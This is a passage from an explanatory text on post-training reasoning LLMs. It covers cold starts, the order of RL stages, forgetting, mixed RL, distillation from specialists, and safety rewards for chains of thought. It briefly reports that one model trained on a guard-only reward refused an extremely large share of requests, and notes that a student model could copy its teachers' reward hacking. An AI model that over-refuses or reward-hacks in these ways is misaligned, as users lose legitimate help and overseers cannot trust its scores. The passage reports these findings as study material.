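RL can also stall on a model that sometimes succeeds. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started from similarly low scores and had the same 250 steps of PPO, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

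Before any RL, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check intermediate results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. To test whether these habits explained the difference, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used different combinations of them. They fine-tuned the models on these solutions, then repeated the RL. Llama improved about as much as Qwen had when the examples included backtracking, even if all of them ended in wrong answers. It reached only 30–35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought or placeholder text of the same length as the real reasoning.

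In this experiment the cold start made useful habits common enough for RL to reinforce them. Further pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected for the same habits, also did this and allowed Llama to match Qwen. Pretraining may also be why DeepSeek could skip the cold start for R1-Zero, whose base model had been trained on a lot of written reasoning. The result for wrong answers is harder to extend to R1 and Qwen3, whose developers kept only correct solutions. Countdown depends on search more than on knowledge, and wrong solutions might do more harm in a subject where the model also has to learn facts.

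The evidence on how large a cold start should be is weaker. DeepSeek reports using thousands of examples, and the Qwen Team recommends using as few as possible. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a cold start with tens of thousands of long chains of thought, meant to teach self-evaluation and correction before RL. Nvidia used far more SFT data for its Nemotron-Cascade models, with about 250,000 examples for software repair alone, each included three times. RL still raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench v6 from 63.1 to 74.6, so a large SFT stage doesn't always prevent RL from helping. On AIME 2024, where SFT had already brought the model to 86.9, RL added only 2.8 points. Without a comparison run that used a small cold start, we can't tell whether the large one improved the final model.

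A developer also can't settle the question by comparing scores just after SFT. The textbook calls SFT quality the ceiling for RL performance, but *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that higher scores after SFT don't always lead to better results after RL, and that optimizing the two stages separately may mislead teams. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment shows one way this could happen. Someone who kept only the Countdown examples with correct answers would have thrown out wrong solutions that prepared Llama for RL just as well.

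### Putting preference training first

R1 went through reasoning RL early and preference RL at the end. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reversed this order. It started from Qwen3's 8- and 14-billion-parameter base models and, after SFT, ran RLHF with a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs of responses. Four more rounds of RL followed, one each for instruction following, mathematics, programming contests and software engineering. Every round used GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's scores after each step.

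| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 43.1 |

RLHF raised the ArenaHard score by 16.2 points, and all the later steps together lowered it by 3.6, or 22% of the gain. The instruction-following step accounted for 2.9 of those lost points. The three rounds on mathematics, code and software lowered the score by only 0.7, so reasoning RL left the effects of preference training almost intact. RL doesn't always preserve these effects, since it removed the whole AlpacaEval gain from DPO in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

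The worst interference was between two stages that both concern what users want. RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 13.6 points in the 14B model and by about 21 in the two 8B models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's, and to a reward model whose scoring can conflict with strict instructions. For instance, a reader might prefer a fuller summary even if it breaks a word limit. If one divides the stages into capability training and alignment, this conflict falls within alignment.

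RLHF also produced 9.2 of the 11.5 points that the model gained on LiveCodeBench over the whole sequence, even though its prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. Nvidia says RLHF made responses less wordy and repetitive, so the model could reason better within a fixed length. The stage capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and unfinished ones usually scored badly, so part of the benefit may have come from pressure to be brief, which a developer could apply without preference data. At DeepSeek, by contrast, a helpfulness reward had lowered R1's performance on Codeforces. The choice of prompts may matter, because Nvidia found early in the project that leaving mathematics prompts in RLHF lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

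In an early study, Nvidia ran mathematics and code RL before RLHF. It then found that with RLHF first, mathematics RL started from a stronger model and needed far fewer steps. Swapping RLHF and instruction following gave "much worse results", while skipping instruction following before mathematics RL gave "very similar results". Nvidia publishes no scores for these comparisons, but the results suggest that order matters for some pairs of stages and hardly at all for others.

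The team also changed the instruction-following stage to protect what RLHF had taught. A rule that only checks constraints gives full marks to a badly written summary if it is short enough, and early runs with such a rule lowered ArenaHard scores. For the models that always think, Nvidia therefore used the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response passes the rule,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

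where $z$ is the reward model's score, standardized within the group, and σ is the logistic function from InstructGPT's reward model. A response of average quality that follows the instructions earns 1.5, one that is a standard deviation better earns 1.73, and a beautifully written one that breaks them earns nothing.

The mathematics stage depended less on earlier training. Nvidia applied the same recipe to five different 8B checkpoints, and all reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. The recipe starts with a 24,000-token limit, which brings models that reason at different lengths to a similar length. The 14B model was already so accurate that the team raised this initial limit to avoid making it worse.

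Nvidia moved one of Qwen3's stages as well. Qwen3 learned its non-thinking mode after reasoning RL and lost some mathematical ability. One of Nvidia's 8B models learned both modes during the first SFT, from paired responses to the same general prompts, and trained on both in RLHF. It scored about the same as a thinking-only 8B model, with 80.1 against 81.4 on AIME 2025 and 89.5 against 88.8 on AIME 2024. Qwen3's loss was therefore probably not an inevitable result of having two modes, although Nvidia changed the data as well as the order.

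### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than fine-tuning

Nvidia's later stages may have erased so little because they were all RL. In RL the model trains on its own responses, so old behaviour that still earns a reward keeps appearing in the training data. Wang and colleagues add that their rewards overlapped across domains and that they kept each domain's prompts distinct, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

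*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) directly compared SFT with GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with one or the other on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, under dozens of settings, and then tested on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal, especially after mathematics. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty can't explain the difference.

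Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and RL tends to reach one close to the original model. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.2, another correct answer B with probability 0.05, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Rejection sampling keeps A and B in their original ratio, so the resulting model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39, and the researchers prove that no model that is always right can have a smaller divergence. SFT on examples that all give B would also give perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00.

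The divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on old ones. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier, which the researchers could train to convergence. Measures of how far the classifier's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. The best predictor was the divergence averaged over the original model's outputs, but the proof concerns the divergence averaged over the trained model's outputs, which predicted the classifier's forgetting slightly less well.

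Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the rival idea that RL forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from wrong answers but used examples from outside the model forgot about as much as SFT. Whether the model generated its own training examples therefore mattered more than whether they included wrong answers.

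SFT doesn't have to cause much forgetting if its examples suit the model. When the researchers used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, the new model forgot no more than the RL-trained one had. R1's second SFT started from the base model and used outputs from a model trained with RL from the same base, so it may have disturbed the base model less than human-written solutions would have. This reasoning doesn't apply to the general examples from DeepSeek-V3.

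*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives another example of why a good match matters. SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test outside its training domain. The paper attributes the difference to the closer match between the two Qwen models. But the Gemma model, unlike the Qwen base model, had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had more to forget.

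### The non-decoupling theorems

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a more general claim in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*. They say they prove that SFT and RL cannot be decoupled in either order, because the later stage always undoes some of the gains from the earlier one.

For RL after SFT, they assume that the SFT model reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly, and that RL then reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with that model as the reference. The SFT loss rises by

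$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] \ge 0.$$

Suppose half the examples for a question give one answer, which earns a reward of 1, and half give another, which earns 0. At β = 1, RL raises the probability of the rewarded answer from 50% to 73%. The SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81, even though the model now gives the better answer more often.

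The result is unsurprising given the assumptions, because a model that fits its data perfectly can only fit it worse after a change. It also doesn't show that a loss is inevitable, since $C$ is zero when all the examples for each question earn the same reward, which leaves RL nothing to change. The reasoning samples in R1's second SFT were all correct, so under an accuracy reward the theorem predicts no interference from them.

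For SFT after RL, Niu and colleagues assume that the RL model is at a local maximum of expected reward and that the reward falls at least in proportion to the KL divergence as the model moves away. It follows that the reward must drop if SFT moves the model by more than some minimum. These assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion, and they rule out the common case where a question has several correct solutions and SFT shifts probability from one to another without reducing the reward. RL with a KL penalty also generally stops short of the maximum reward, so SFT on correct answers could raise it further. A weaker result in the same paper does not assume a maximum and allows SFT to raise the reward by a limited amount.

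The researchers also tried both orders on the same data, a set of 10,657 English sentences that Qwen3-0.6B had to judge as grammatical or not. When RL followed SFT, the loss on held-out SFT examples jumped and ended up higher than the base model's. When SFT followed RL, accuracy fell to about 67%, below the base model's roughly 69%. Because the paper reports loss for one order and accuracy for the other, we can't tell from it which order makes the better classifier. A higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. InstructGPT's developers found that people preferred SFT models that had trained past their lowest loss. And since SFT after RL left the model less accurate than it was before any training, the SFT stage itself may have been poor, regardless of the order.

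### Interference and unity

Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and RL as "a single joint optimization problem", but interference alone doesn't support that. Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier became worse at recognizing clothes when they trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. Those two tasks interfered because they used the same network, and nobody would call them one method. Niu and colleagues' explanation, that SFT and RL have mismatched objectives, fits the separate-optimizations view at least as well.

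Developers' retuning of a stage to suit an earlier one is better evidence that the stages form a single method. Nvidia redesigned its instruction-following reward because RLHF had come first. Mistral found that the cold start made Magistral Small's responses much less varied, so it set GRPO's upper clipping limit at 0.3 to encourage exploration, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 in its other training. Neither company published a full comparison of the best settings with and without the earlier stage, so the size of that stage's effect on them is unknown.

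The dependence with the clearest experimental support is that RL needs a model that already shows useful behaviour some of the time. Pretraining, a cold start or ordinary chat training can each supply that behaviour, so RL doesn't depend on any particular one of these stages. Gandhi and colleagues established RL's dependence on existing behaviour with 3-billion-parameter models on a single game. The evidence on order comes from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between divergence and forgetting is untested at the scale of leading models. At R1's 671 billion parameters, R1-Zero shows that a developer can skip the cold start, but DeepSeek published no version of R1 with its stages in a different order.

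## Replacing the sequence with mixed training or merged specialists

Later stages can erode what earlier ones taught, so some developers no longer train on different kinds of reward in sequence. One alternative is to train on every kind of reward at once. Another is to train a separate copy of the model, called a specialist, for each domain and then combine the specialists into one model. DeepSeek has used both approaches. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that mostly follows that of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but replaces the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation from specialists.

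### One run with several rewards

In mixed RL, the training prompts come from several domains, and each domain keeps its own reward. If $p_d$ is the share of prompts from domain $d$, $\mathcal{D}_d$ is the set of those prompts and $r_d$ is the domain's reward, the run maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \sum_d p_d\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_d,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_d(x,y)\big].$$

Mixed training is appealing because it keeps every skill in the training data, so the model keeps training on mathematics while it learns to chat. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so differences in reward scale between domains don't matter, and developers balance the domains largely by setting each one's share $p_d$ of the training data.

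Writing the goals as one sum doesn't make them one goal, and the same is true of Lv and colleagues' common objective. If training could set the response probabilities for each prompt independently, the best way to answer a mathematics problem would depend only on the mathematics reward, and training on separate sets of prompts together or in sequence would give the same result. Mixing and order matter in practice because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

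Mixed RL doesn't stop domains from interfering with each other, as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's losses on AlpacaEval showed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another case. The AI company Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, partly through a mixed RL run on conversation, instruction following and other aspects of an assistant's behaviour. In some tasks, a simulated user held back information that the model had to ask for. After training on these tasks, the model also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection then added two graders to the helpfulness reward, one to penalize padding and one to penalize withholding an answer.

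Adding one kind of task had therefore changed which reward worked best for another. Interactions like this make separate stages look like parts of one method, and this one occurred within a single run.

The same run included a reward for *knowledge calibration*, which teaches the model to admit when it doesn't know something. A correct answer scores 1, an admission 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. If 15 of 16 responses admit ignorance and one guesses, a correct guess gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as under a plain accuracy reward, but a wrong guess gets −3.87 instead of 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Reflection devoted about 3% of the RL mixture to this reward.

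### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, using SFT on that domain's data and then GRPO with that domain's reward. It also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties and context windows. The final model offers three levels, including one without thinking.

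For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek now has the model in training score responses against written rubrics, in place of a separate reward model that outputs a single number. RL improves the model's judging along with its answers. According to DeepSeek, this requires few human annotations and gives robust scores because the model can reason about what it is scoring.

Because the same weights generate and judge answers, better reasoning can change which answers the model rates highly. This makes it harder to separate capability training from alignment training. When judging, the model may also overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing.

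### One prompt through the multi-teacher loss

DeepSeek combines more than ten specialists by training one student to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities it assigns to text, $N$ for the number of specialists and $\pi_{E_i}$ for the probabilities that specialist $i$ assigns. The weight $w_i$ usually reflects how important that specialist is. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is measured on text the student generates. The formula sums over all specialists, but DeepSeek explains that the student learns from whichever one is relevant to the task.

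Suppose a prompt asks for all solutions of $x^2 = 2x$. The mathematics specialist is the teacher, and the student starts writing its own solution. After restating the equation, the student has to choose its next word. For simplicity, suppose that only three words are possible.

| Next word | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | ln(specialist ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 |
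| Subtract | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 |
| Factor | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.39 |

Dividing by $x$ is a mistake because it loses the solution $x = 0$. The divergence at this point is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 1.04. Training reduces it by moving probability from "Divide" to the other two words.

If the student has written "Divide", the specialist scores the words that follow with that mistake already in the text. It may give a high probability to a remark that $x$ could be zero, which teaches the student to recover from its own error. A flawless solution written by the specialist would not have taught this. No program checks whether the student eventually finds both solutions, 0 and 2. The answer key that helped train the specialist affects the student only through the specialist's probabilities.

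A version of the loss that needs less compute scores only the word the student wrote, using the last column of the table. The score could be −1.95 or +1.39 depending on the word, and DeepSeek says this variation often makes training unstable. Song and Zheng also point out that penalizing a bad word doesn't indicate what the student should write instead. The penalty raises the other words' raw scores in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so "Subtract" would get twice the boost of "Factor", although the specialist gives them almost equal probabilities. DeepSeek therefore compares the two models' probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

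### How other developers combine specialists

Xiaomi used the method before DeepSeek-V4. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents it as the last of three post-training stages and as a form of RL, with the teachers supplying the reward. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Xiaomi's training can also include a reward for the outcome. For the later MiMo-V2.5, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the combined advantage as

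$$\hat{A} = \hat{A}^{\text{OPD}} + \alpha\,\hat{A}^{\text{ORM}},$$

where the first term measures agreement with the teacher, the second measures success at the task and α sets the balance. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3. The teacher's term is ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.51. If the response turns out to be correct and earns an outcome advantage of +1.73, then with α = 0.5 the total is about +0.35. The model becomes more likely to write the token even though the teacher disapproved, which is how a student can learn to do better than its teacher.

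MiMo-V2.5's teachers also include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs. This works like InstructGPT's KL penalty, but only on selected prompts.

The Korean company Upstage left the outcome reward out. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists: three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for "preference & alignment" (instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention). Upstage argues that each specialist has already been through RL, so its probabilities reflect its reward, and that the student only has to match the specialists, not surpass them. Without an outcome reward, the student also needs to write only one response per prompt instead of a group, so the same amount of computing covers more prompts. Upstage adds that there is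 no reward for the student to hack. That is true of the last stage, but a student that copies the specialists faithfully will also copy any reward hacking they learned.

Beam has only two teachers, an "agentic expert" for reasoning and agent tasks and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Reflection sends mathematics, code and search tasks to the agentic expert, and conversation, safety and knowledge calibration to the alignment expert. For instruction following and long documents, each response is equally likely to go to either expert. Like Upstage, Reflection adds no outcome reward.

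Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts distillation between rounds of RL. After SFT, the model is trained with RL on instruction following and then on several domains together. On-policy distillation then combines specialist skills in one model to limit the damage from earlier stages. Four more rounds of RL follow, starting with RLHF. Instruction following now comes before RLHF, but that order worked much worse in the first Nemotron-Cascade, so the better order seems to depend on the other stages.

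| Model | Teachers | Outcome reward during distillation? | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Domain specialists | Optional | End of post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | None in the published loss | End of post-training |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | No | End of post-training |
| Beam | Two experts | No | End of post-training |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Specialists from several domains | Not compared here | RLHF, then long-context, code and software RL |

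Other developers use different losses, so "one final loss" describes individual pipelines better than the field as a whole. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model with four teachers that uses the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{E}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups all the others together. In the equation example, this divergence would be about 0.82 instead of 1.04. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps verifiable rewards during distillation for a model small enough to run in a car or robot.

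### How well students match their teachers

Reflection compares Beam with both experts on 15 benchmarks, and the merged model scores higher than the best listed expert on 11 of them. The table shows some of these results. A dash means Reflection did not use that expert as a teacher for the skill.

| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
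| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The two experts' AA-Omniscience scores fit their training. Reflection says that knowledge calibration teaches the model when to answer, not new facts. The expert trained to admit ignorance scored far higher than the one trained to solve problems, and the merged model kept that advantage with almost no loss in mathematics. These benchmarks don't cover safety, but Reflection reports separately that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

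A student that only copies its teachers shouldn't outperform them, so some of the gains need another explanation. Before distillation, Reflection fine-tuned the student on both experts' SFT data and on responses the experts generated, which gave it a wider range of examples than either expert had. The student may also have combined skills from both, for instance when using tools. SFT alone did not bring it up to the experts' level, but the table doesn't include the student's scores before distillation, so it doesn't show how much each step contributed.

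*MOPD* (2026) reports a similar result for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that matched or beat its teachers on most benchmarks. The choice of teacher mattered a great deal in another of the paper's experiments, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers first used specialists trained from the same starting model, then replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with different habits. With a loss that compared the most probable tokens, training collapsed around step 18, and two benchmark scores fell from about 52 and 65 to below 1. With a loss that scored only the written token, the same scores fell less, to about 46 and 52.

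Even a good teacher therefore needs a student close enough to learn from it. The Qwen Team had successfully used the same 235B model as a teacher, but its students first trained on responses from the larger models. A developer who changes the teachers may likewise first have to change the student, so specialist training and distillation belong together by the test of whether a change in one stage alters what the others should do.

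### Merging weights without training

Specialists that start from the same model can also be combined by arithmetic. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the shared starting model and $\theta_k$ is one of $K$ specialists, an equal merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, tested this on five image-and-text specialists built from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They randomly dropped some of each specialist's changes and scaled up the rest before merging. The table shows average scores over 19 benchmarks, before and after 50 updates of on-policy distillation from the five specialists.

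| Starting model | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| One model with SFT on all five domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Best single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge of all five | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Target: the best specialist in each domain | 70.9 | – |

The merge alone gained 9.5 of the 12.8 points that separate the base model from the target. Without the merge, the base model needed about 200 distillation updates to gain as much. Short distillation after the merge closed two thirds of the remaining gap. The final model trailed the leading specialist by 1.4 to 1.9 points in four domains and beat it by 1.1 in the fifth. These results support DeepSeek's view that merging weights loses some performance, but they also show that merging achieves much of the improvement with little compute.

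The comparison is complicated because the best single specialist scored higher than the merge before distillation and had already gone through SFT on data from all five domains. Training the specialists also took far more compute than 50 updates, so the table compares ways of combining them, not the total compute each approach requires.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a more selective method to merge the weights of two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 specialists, one for mathematics and one for code. For each layer, the method solves for the weights that best reproduce each specialist's output on the inputs the layer receives when that specialist reads its own answers.

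Suppose mathematics training raised one weight by 0.10, code training lowered it by 0.10, and the statistic for that weight's input is nine times as large for mathematics as for code. A simple average would leave the weight unchanged, while this method would raise it by (9 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.10)/10 = 0.08.

The merged model averaged 61.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist. It scored below the better specialist on most of them, including AIME 2025 (38.3 against 43.3), but it had no weak domain. The researchers ran the specialists and the merged model in different number formats, which can shift scores slightly. A few of the mathematics specialist's answers used for the statistics had got stuck in repetition and contained a large share of the tokens. Including them removed the method's advantage over simple weight arithmetic on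 AIME 2025.

DeepSeek's claim that distillation also avoids the losses of mixed RL has less support, and DeepSeek gives no scores with it. The nearest comparison in Chang and colleagues' table is the single model trained with SFT on pooled data. It trailed the relevant specialist in every domain, but pooling examples for imitation is different from pooling rewards. A fair test would start both approaches from the same base model, give them the same prompts and count the compute used to train every specialist. Chang and colleagues also cite one study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched on-policy distillation, so it is not settled whether the student has to learn from its own text.

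### Is alignment a detachable part?

Beam's alignment expert appears to be replaceable, but only before the merge. Reflection trained and evaluated it separately, and could in principle combine a different alignment expert with the same agentic expert. Upstage could likewise replace its safety specialist and keep the other eleven. If a developer can do that without retraining the rest, it largely supports the separate-optimizations view. After the merge, however, the released model has one set of weights, and changing its behaviour means either distilling again or training further, with the usual risk of interference.

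Developers also disagree about what belongs in the alignment part of training. Upstage puts instruction following in its alignment family, Reflection divides it evenly between the two experts, and Nvidia trains it before distillation and reserves the term "human alignment" for the RLHF that comes afterwards. If alignment were a natural component of post-training, its boundary should be easier to find. The boundary is least clear for instruction following, which requires both understanding a task and doing what someone asked.

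Reflection also tested for what it calls "split-braining", in which the merged model acts like one expert on some prompts and like the other expert on different prompts. It hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. However, the models sometimes did not respond to small changes in a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. A user with a mathematics problem may therefore benefit less from the alignment training than a user who wants to chat.

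### Matching teachers as an aim

On the opposite reading, distillation from specialists provides the single objective that R1's sequence lacked. Every prompt has the same kind of loss, and developers judge every skill, including mathematics and safety, by how closely the student matches its teacher.

But agreement with a teacher doesn't measure the teacher's quality. If Upstage had trained its safety specialist to comply with every request, the distillation loss would have the same formula and the same minimum of zero. Upstage set the standards for a good assistant earlier, when it chose each specialist's reward.

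In KL-penalized RL, a specialist that reaches its optimum has output probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_d/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. A student that matches each such specialist on that specialist's prompts, as DeepSeek-V4's distillation aims to do, therefore ends with the same policy that mixed RL would have reached with the same starting model, rewards and penalty. In practice, specialists stop well short of their optimum, so the student also learns their mistakes and incompletely trained behavior.

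Weight merging is further evidence that distillation mainly copies what the specialists have already learned. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, an equal merge of the specialists' weights recovered about three quarters of their gains, even though merging uses no loss function. If merging can achieve most of what training on the final loss achieves, the shared loss is a weak reason to call the whole pipeline one method.

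Distillation does more than copy when two teachers share a prompt. Suppose Beam is answering a request with a length limit, and the alignment expert gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping at a certain point while the agentic expert gives it 0.2. With an even chance of either teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's probability is proportional to the square root of the two multiplied together:

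$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2}}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8}} = 0.6.$$

The compromise comes from Reflection's decision to divide these prompts evenly. Neither expert behaves this way and no reward targeted it, so for this type of request the merging stage determines part of what the model is trained to do.

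## Whether the final stage aligns the reasoning or only the answer

A reasoning model's response has two parts, the chain of thought and the answer that follows, which DeepSeek calls the summary. A preference reward can score either part or both. R1's two reward models differed in which parts they scored, so the last RL stage rewarded the chain of thought and the answer differently.

### What R1's reward models scored

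The helpfulness reward model scored only the summary. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this focuses the score on how useful and relevant the response is, while "minimizing interference with the underlying reasoning process". The safety reward model scored both the summary and the chain of thought, because harmful content can appear anywhere in the generated text.

The helpfulness score is therefore unaffected by any reasoning that the summary leaves out. Suppose a user asks which of two phones to buy. The model might compare the cameras and batteries, or it might choose the more expensive phone at once and then look for arguments for it. If both chains of thought lead to the same summary, they get the same score.

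But training still changes reasoning that the reward model doesn't score. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a summary scores one standard deviation above its group's average, every token of the reasoning before it also gets an advantage of +1. Training therefore reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before high-scoring summaries, whether or not it is sound. The fall in R1's Codeforces performance under the helpfulness reward fits this, because those problems depend on reasoning and that reward model never scored any.

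The safety reward covers more of each response but fewer prompts, 12,000 of the 78,000 general ones. It gives the whole response a single score. If the chain of thought describes something dangerous and the answer then refuses, a low score makes both the dangerous passage and the refusal less likely. DeepSeek trained this reward model only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, not to give higher scores to refusals that weigh the risks than to automatic ones.

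DeepSeek's preference benchmarks, like the helpfulness reward, don't assess the reasoning. On AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, DeepSeek showed the judge only the summary, so that long responses would have no advantage. R1's 25.5-point gain on AlpacaEval in the last stage therefore applies only to its answers and doesn't measure whether people would approve of the reasoning.

Qwen3 is harder to classify because the Qwen Team doesn't specify whether the "model responses" scored by its reward model for human preferences include the thinking block. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names no safety reward for general RL. For pretraining, however, the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the text.

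Later work by Alibaba suggests that Qwen3's post-training left a lot of safety work undone, at least in a small model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes further RL on Qwen3-4B that raised its safety score, measured by the WildGuard classifier, from about 60 to above 97 in both thinking and non-thinking modes. The first version of the reward came only from a guard model (a model that detects unsafe responses). It produced near-perfect safety by making the model refuse an extremely large share of requests, so the team then used a hybrid reward that also penalized needless refusals.

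### R1's own safety tests

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without an external filter it runs on its own service. The filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and DeepSeek-V3's verdict determines whether the service withdraws the response. People who download R1's weights don't get this filter.

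On six public safety benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 with the filter and 85.9 without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 94.6 and GPT-4o 92.2. The entire difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gives a separate unfiltered score.

HarmBench also offers the most direct evidence on whether the last stage aligned R1's reasoning. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 when the judge evaluated the whole response and 58.0 when it evaluated only the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but doesn't write a long chain of thought, scored 67.0. R1's reasoning therefore accounts for 23 of the 32 points between the two models, and its answers account for the other 9. R1's answers were a good deal safer than its reasoning, even though the safety reward covered both.

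The failures may be milder than they look from those numbers. DeepSeek traces R1's low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a well-known song. A model that recalled a verse in its reasoning but refused to give it in its answer would pass only if the judge couldn't see the reasoning. On the other five benchmarks, hiding the reasoning changed R1's score by at most 1.1 points, and lowered it on two.

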